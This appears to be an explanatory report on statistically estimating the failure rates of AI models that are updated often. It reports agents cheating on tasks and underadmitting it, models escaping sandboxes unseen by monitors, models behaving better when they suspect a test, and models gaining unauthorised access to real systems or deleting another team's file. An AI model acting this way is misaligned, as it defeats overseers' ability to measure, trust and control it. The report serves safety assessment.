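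The limit also matters for a series of updates. If each of 12 monthly updates has a 95 percent chance of being no worse than the version before it, and these outcomes are independent, the chance that all 12 were no worse is 54 percent. If they aren't independent, it could be as low as 40 percent. By then the first version's record is weak evidence about the latest one, unless the versions in between have also built up substantial records. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues left the problem of combining experience across many changes for future work.

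### What could justify confidence in a retrained model?

The claim that a new version is no worse than the old one is strongest when the developers only add protection. If they attach an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, the combination fails dangerously only in situations where the old system would have failed too. Salako and colleagues point out that this holds however good or bad the old system was. Some doubt remains, because added safety equipment occasionally causes accidents. A filter that blocks certain answers from an unchanged language model is comparable, provided blocking an answer never counts as a failure.

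Fixing known defects can also support an unconditional claim, because the fix should help no matter what other defects the program has. Salako and colleagues suggest setting φ based on how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable. This reasoning suits repairs to ordinary code better than it suits further training, which can have side effects as broad as emergent misalignment.

A model retrained from scratch is closer to a replacement built by better methods. Its developers may reasonably expect an improvement on average, but if the old model was unusually safe, the new one is more likely to fall short of it. This makes unconditional improvement hard to defend, and if developers assume only an average improvement, evidence that the old model was safe can count against the new one. Developers also often retrain a model to make it more capable, which gives no reason to expect it to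 be safer. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues make the same point about changes meant to improve a car's performance.

The track record of earlier updates is a more promising source. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every possible share of harmful updates as equally likely. After k harmless updates in a row, the chance that the next will also be harmless is (k + 1)/(k + 2). Justifying a φ of 95 percent therefore takes 18 harmless updates in a row, or a year and a half at one update a month. Justifying 99 percent takes 98 updates, or just over eight years. The calculation also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones.

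This calculation also assumes that the developer knows which earlier updates did harm. They can find out by measuring each version if the failure is common. But if it happens once in ten million uses, they would need tens of millions of uses of every version to be sure, and with that much evidence about the latest version they would hardly need the old record. Track records are therefore most useful for failures common enough to measure within a version's lifetime.

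The confidence also has to refer to a specific kind of failure. In Sheng and Lu's tests, overall accuracy rose in 29 of 30 comparisons, which might suggest a φ of about 97 percent for accuracy. That figure wouldn't cover other kinds of failure, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the kind of failure matters for record-keeping too. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. If the log doesn't record which of these happened, even a calculation meant to be conservative can give dangerously optimistic results.

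Finally, the claim has to cover changes in use. Littlewood and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to an unchanged system in a new environment, and cite Ariane 5 as a case where engineers wrongly believed the new environment was no more demanding. A more capable AI model can cause such a change by itself, since people will give it harder and riskier tasks.

Evidence for φ is easier to find when only the environment changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with its software unchanged. Weather and traffic records can show how often the car will meet difficult situations, and in their example the share of difficult situations falls from 14 to 9 percent. They take this as grounds for 90 percent confidence that summer is no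 worse. On their figures, 1,000 failure-free winter situations are worth about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. They list retraining among the changes that make old evidence uncertain, but leave software updates to future work.

If nobody can justify a high φ, the developer can still limit the harm from a bad update while building a record. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how quickly a company can expand a fleet of self-driving cars this way. They calculate how much more driving the fleet can do before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed level, rather than trying to prove a tiny accident rate. Each period without an accident extends this allowance, and a larger fleet uses it up sooner. For example, an allowance of 10,000 trips lasts ten weeks at 1,000 trips a week but only five weeks at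 2,000. If the software is updated partway through, the developer must again ask how far the old version's record applies to the new one, because the allowance was based on the old version's trips.

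## How can the failure rate of a frequently updated AI model be estimated?

Suppose an AI model handles 30,000 tasks a month without a serious failure, and its developer replaces it every month. The 3/n rule gives each version an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 tasks, based on that version's record alone. Pooling a year of records gives 360,000 tasks and lowers the bound to one in 120,000, but the lower bound applies to the current version only if the failure rate never changed.

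If the failure rate did change between versions, the pooled record limits only the average rate of the twelve versions. Eleven versions that never fail, followed by one that fails once in 10,000 tasks, have the same average as twelve versions that each fail once in 120,000, and are just as likely to get through the year without a failure. The pooled record therefore can't rule out a bad latest version any better than that version's own record can. Even if each update has only a 5 percent chance of doing harm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 independent updates will.

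### A record for each version

Estimating the failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of tasks for each version, but public lists of incidents usually lack the count of tasks. Hong and colleagues linked 72 of 126 incidents in a database compiled mainly from news reports to reliability, and 29 of those 72 involved deaths or injuries. A failure rate can't be calculated from these counts alone.

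Salako and Muhammad describe a suitable log for a self-driving car's safety monitor. Each decision is labelled with the software version and driving conditions, such as version 5.2 on dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. For a language model, the label should cover the weights, standing instructions, available tools and type of task.

Estimating a model's failure rate requires a record of which model produced each answer, because the product's name doesn't always identify it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the safety filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model. If the log recorded only "Fable 5.2", the older model's successes and failures would be counted as the new model's.

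Blocked actions also make the failure rate harder to estimate. If a monitor brakes and the car stops safely, the log doesn't show whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Salako and Muhammad recommend using the data recorded before the monitor stepped in to reconstruct what would have happened. Similarly, a developer who wants to know how often a model attempts something harmful has to examine the actions that a filter stopped.

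The 3/n rule also assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently, but one user may send the same troublesome request a hundred times. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with an extra parameter for the chance that one failure immediately follows another. If that chance is 90 percent, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a failure-free record counts for only a tenth as many tasks. The 30,000 tasks would then support a bound of one in 1,000. Salako and Zhao found that ignoring this possibility can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

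### Giving both versions the same tasks

A developer can compare two versions more precisely by giving both the same tasks. Suppose the old version fails 1,000 of 10,000 test tasks and the new one fails 960. If the versions had received different tasks, a gap of 40 could easily be due to chance, because chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 42.

Now suppose both versions received the same tasks, and the new one fixed 60 failures and introduced 20. The other 9,920 tasks don't show which version is better, because both got the same result on them. Chance would typically shift the difference between failures fixed and introduced by only about nine, so the gap of 40 is good evidence of improvement. Testing each version on a separate set of tasks would take about 22 times as many tasks to reach the same precision.

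Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version may pass a task once and fail it the next time. The developer should therefore run the old version twice. If 20 tasks pass only in the first run and another 20 pass only in the second, all 20 apparent regressions in the new version could be noise, though the net gain of 40 would still be real.

Paired tests help much less when failures are rare. Suppose the old version's long record shows that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, and the new version then passes 10,000 tasks that the old one also passed. By the 3/n rule, the update could have broken as many as three tasks in 10,000. Adding the two rates gives a bound for the new version of about one failure in 3,200 tasks. Testing the new version alone on the same 10,000 tasks would have given about the same bound.

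Tasks that involve actions are also hard to repeat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's tests, in which an AI agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Testers have to restore that file before they can give the next version the same task. If the new version acts differently at the first step, the rest of the recording of the earlier run no longer applies.

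### Letting old evidence fade

Instead of keeping or discarding old records entirely, a developer can reduce their weight with each update. At a weight of 50 percent, last month's 30,000 tasks count as 15,000, those of the month before as 7,500, and so on. After a year without failures, the bound depends on the weight:

| Weight kept at each update | Tasks counted after 12 versions | Bound on the failure rate |
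|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 90% | 215,000 | 1 in 72,000 |
| 100% | 360,000 | 1 in 120,000 |

The same failure-free year can give bounds on the failure rate that differ twelvefold, depending on how much weight evidence from earlier versions receives. That year's record provides no basis for choosing the weight. For common failures, a developer can find the weight that would have best predicted the failure rates of earlier versions. The weight should also depend on the update, since rewording an instruction usually changes a model's behaviour less than retraining it from scratch.

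Even with a well-chosen weight, the estimated failure rate rises slowly after a bad release. If the latest version fails once in 1,000 tasks, it will produce about 30 failures in its first month. At a weight of 50 percent, the developer divides those 30 failures by 60,000 tasks and estimates one failure in 2,000, which is half the true rate.

### Versions that vary around a trend

A *hierarchical model* uses the differences between earlier versions to work out how much their records should count. It assumes that each version has its own failure rate and that these rates vary around a trend. For version v, a simple form is

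ln(rate) = a + bv + e<sub>v</sub>.

Here a and b describe the trend, and e<sub>v</sub> is version v's departure from it. The model uses logarithms because failure rates tend to differ by multiples. If the standard deviation of e<sub>v</sub> is ln 3, or about 1.1, a version's failure rate typically differs from the trend by a factor of three.

Suppose the developer knows the trend perfectly, and it puts the next version at one failure in 100,000 tasks. About 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the next version's failure rate could be higher or lower by a factor of up to e<sup>1.96 × 1.1</sup>, or about 8.6. That gives a range from one failure in 860,000 tasks to one in 11,600. More data on old versions cannot narrow this range, because the range comes from real differences between versions.

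In practice the developer also has to estimate the trend and the spread, which widens the range further. These figures assume that the estimated spread is a factor of three and that the developer has measured each old version's failure rate exactly.

| What the developer knows | 95% range for the next version |
|---|---|
| Typical rate and spread both known | 8.6 times either way |
| Both estimated from 12 versions, with no trend | 12 times either way |
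| Both estimated from 4 versions, with no trend | 50 times either way |
| Trend and spread estimated from 12 versions | 18 times either way |

Once the new version starts handling tasks, the model combines its record with the history. The calculation is easiest if the rates follow a gamma distribution, as in Littlewood's model of unequal faults. A spread of a factor of three corresponds to a shape parameter of about 1.25. If the average rate is one in 100,000, the estimate after k failures in n tasks is

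(1.25 + k)/(125,000 + n).

The history therefore counts as 1.25 failures in 125,000 tasks, even if it covers many millions of tasks. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, the estimated failure rate is one in 124,000, with a 95 percent upper bound of about one in 45,000. This bound lies between the one in 10,000 from the version's own record and the one in 120,000 from pooling.

History matters less for common failures. If the average rate were one in 1,000, the whole history would carry only as much weight as 1,250 tasks, or little more than a day's use. The statistical model can also understate a real deterioration. If the new version fails three times in its first 30,000 tasks, its observed failure rate is one in 10,000, but the rarer-failure model above estimates one in about 36,000 because it attributes part of the increase to chance.

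The developer in the opening example has seen no serious failures in any version, and so can't use them to estimate how much the rate of serious failures varies between versions. The developer would have to estimate the variation from milder, more frequent failures and assume that the rate of serious ones varies by about as much.

### How far apart are real versions?

A factor of three is in line with some recent measurements. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It gives every model the same 25 scenarios and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent, a ratio of 3.4. If versions varied around a constant rate by a factor of three, about four pairs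 in ten would differ by a factor of at least 3.4. The Opus 5.5 figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

Differences can be larger. Anthropic tested whether its models would use files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, a nearly thirteenfold drop over two updates. With the same assumed spread, about one pair in ten would differ this much by chance. Two comparisons are too few to estimate the spread, and training against this behaviour may explain much of the drop.

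Other tests of the same model can give the opposite result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched them. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic measured how often a model broke the rules, whereas AISI measured how well it could escape when told to. A model can become better at escaping while becoming less inclined to try.

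The 45 percent also excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Comparing that figure with another model's success rate per attempt would show a difference that came only from the choice of denominator.

Failure rates from different tests are hard to compare, as audits of cheating on cybersecurity tasks show. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs. Those successful runs with cheating made up about 15 percent of all runs. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from a similar test. NIST cautions that its counts come from different models and sample sizes, and that they show what its tool detected rather than how any model behaves in general.

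Changing the wording of the instructions affected the cheating rate about as much as many updates do. In Kouremetis's experiment, strict warnings reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more when warned. A developer comparing two versions therefore has to keep both the tasks and the instructions the same.

### Watching for a jump during release

A developer can collect evidence about a new version while most users still have the old one. Suppose users send 1,000 tasks a day, and the developer randomly assigns 10 percent of them to the new version for a week. If a minor failure normally happens once in 100 tasks, the new version should produce about seven failures in its 700 tasks if the update hasn't changed the rate, and about 21 if it has tripled the rate.

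The developer might withdraw the new version if it fails 13 or more times. This rule would catch the tripled rate about 97 percent of the time and wrongly reject a version with an unchanged failure rate less than 3 percent of the time. Checking the count every day against separate limits would catch bad updates sooner, but the limits would have to be stricter to avoid more false alarms.

Random assignment also keeps changes in use from distorting the comparison. If students return from their holidays that week and send harder questions, both versions receive them. Comparing this month's version with last month's would mix the effect of the update with the effect of the harder questions.

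The method works less well for rare failures. Suppose an update raises the rate of a serious failure from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 1,000. The new version then has about an even chance of completing its 700 tasks without a failure. Staging the release still limits how many people the failure affects, but a first week without failures is weak evidence about whether one will happen later. Developers also have to know which failures to count, as the trial of the GPT-4o update that flattered users showed.

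### Newer models get harder work

People give a more capable model tasks they wouldn't have given the old one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that engineers used the models to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The previous version's record contains no comparable tasks.

A new model could find fewer bugs per hour than its predecessor simply because the predecessor already found the obvious ones. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to search its Firefox browser for security bugs. Its engineer Brian Grinstead, praising Mythos 5.2 in a comment that Pogorelec quotes, said that each round "has left fewer, subtler bugs to find". Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1.

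A failure rate can rise even when a model gets better at every kind of task. Suppose the new version fails half as often as the old one on both easy and hard tasks, but the share of hard tasks grows from 10 to 50 percent:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy tasks | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of hard tasks | 10% | 50% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.29% | 0.53% |

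With the old mix of tasks, the new version would fail 0.145 percent of the time, half as often as the old one. That is the right figure for judging the update, but estimating how many failures users will now experience requires the 0.53 percent figure. Calculating both means keeping separate counts for easy and hard tasks, which leaves fewer failures in each group to estimate from.

Task length creates a similar problem. If an agent has a steady 0.1 percent chance of a serious mistake in each hour of work, it will fail on about one in 1,000 one-hour tasks but about one in 100 ten-hour tasks. For agents that work for long periods, failures per hour or per step may be a better measure than failures per task.

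Changes in safety filters can also alter the mix of requests a model receives. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early tests than Fable 5.1. Some requests that the filters would have diverted from the old model now reach the new one.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests can give the wrong failure rate if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. In AISI's pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when a monitor is watching them.

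An updated model can appear safer in testing only because it classifies more test runs as likely tests. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 1 percent of the runs they classify this way and 5 percent of all others. If the old version classifies half of the test runs as likely tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 3 percent. If the new version does so for 96 percent of them, testers will measure 1.16 percent. Both versions still misbehave in 5 percent of runs in ordinary use, assuming they classify none of those runs as likely tests.

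Testers could count only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, but for the new version that would leave 4 percent of them. This method would also fail to exclude runs in which the model suspects a test but doesn't say so, and models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes.

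Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat, and called those attempts wrong less than half the time. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a new version's cheating is harder to detect, the measured rate can fall while the true rate stays the same.

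Real use avoids the artificial setting, but users may never report the failures that matter most. Developers can replay real tasks in a realistic simulation, or have people check a random sample of ordinary work. Only the checked tasks count towards n. If a model handles a million tasks a month but people check only 30,000 of the results, the bound on its failure rate is no stronger than if it had handled only those 30,000 tasks.

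### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Developers may have only a handful of cases of the most serious failures across all versions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

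Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither is the failure rate of any Claude version, because the transcripts come from several versions and the models had no similar opportunity in most of the larger set. The incidents also weren't independent, since all four happened in tests built by the same outside company. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and one incident is too few to tell whether that version was more dangerous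 than the next.

A test designed to provoke serious failures produces more of them. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, and those actions affected real people and organisations. Nine failures are enough to estimate the failure rate for that test at roughly 11 to 35 percent. But AISI had turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. To apply the result to ordinary use, an assessor would need to know how often users create similar conditions and how often the safeguards would stop the model.

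### Can a trend replace a version's own record?

Developers already use older models as evidence about newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current Claude models, based partly on experience with earlier ones. It also gives separate arguments based on how the company trained and tested the current models. It lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

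Past trends could help to predict a new model's failure rate because developers reuse much of what worked before. In Gray Swan's tests, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so knowing who made a model helps to predict how it will behave. But Opus 5, also from Anthropic, cheated more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat, so forecasting the next model's capability is unlikely to help predict this kind of failure.

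A trend in failure rates predicts improvement more reliably over several releases than over one. Suppose the typical failure rate halves with every release, while individual versions vary independently around that trend by a factor of three. This trend supports only about 67 percent confidence that the next version will be no worse than the current one. For the version four releases from now, that confidence rises to about 96 percent.

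Failures in an earlier version of a model can still be a good reason to worry about a later one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed cybersecurity incidents. These incidents involved other models, but they made Anthropic less certain about the new one.

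A trend can help a developer decide what to build and how much testing to plan. Suppose a service can tolerate one serious failure in 50,000 tasks, and a well-established trend predicts one in 100,000 for the next version. If the spread is a factor of three, the next version has about a 74 percent chance of meeting the requirement. Those odds may justify training the model, but there is still about a one in four chance that it will be too unreliable to release. By the 3/n rule, showing that it meets the requirement from its own record alone would take 150,000 checked tasks without a serious failure. The model would need five months to do that many tasks, and its developer plans to replace it after one month.
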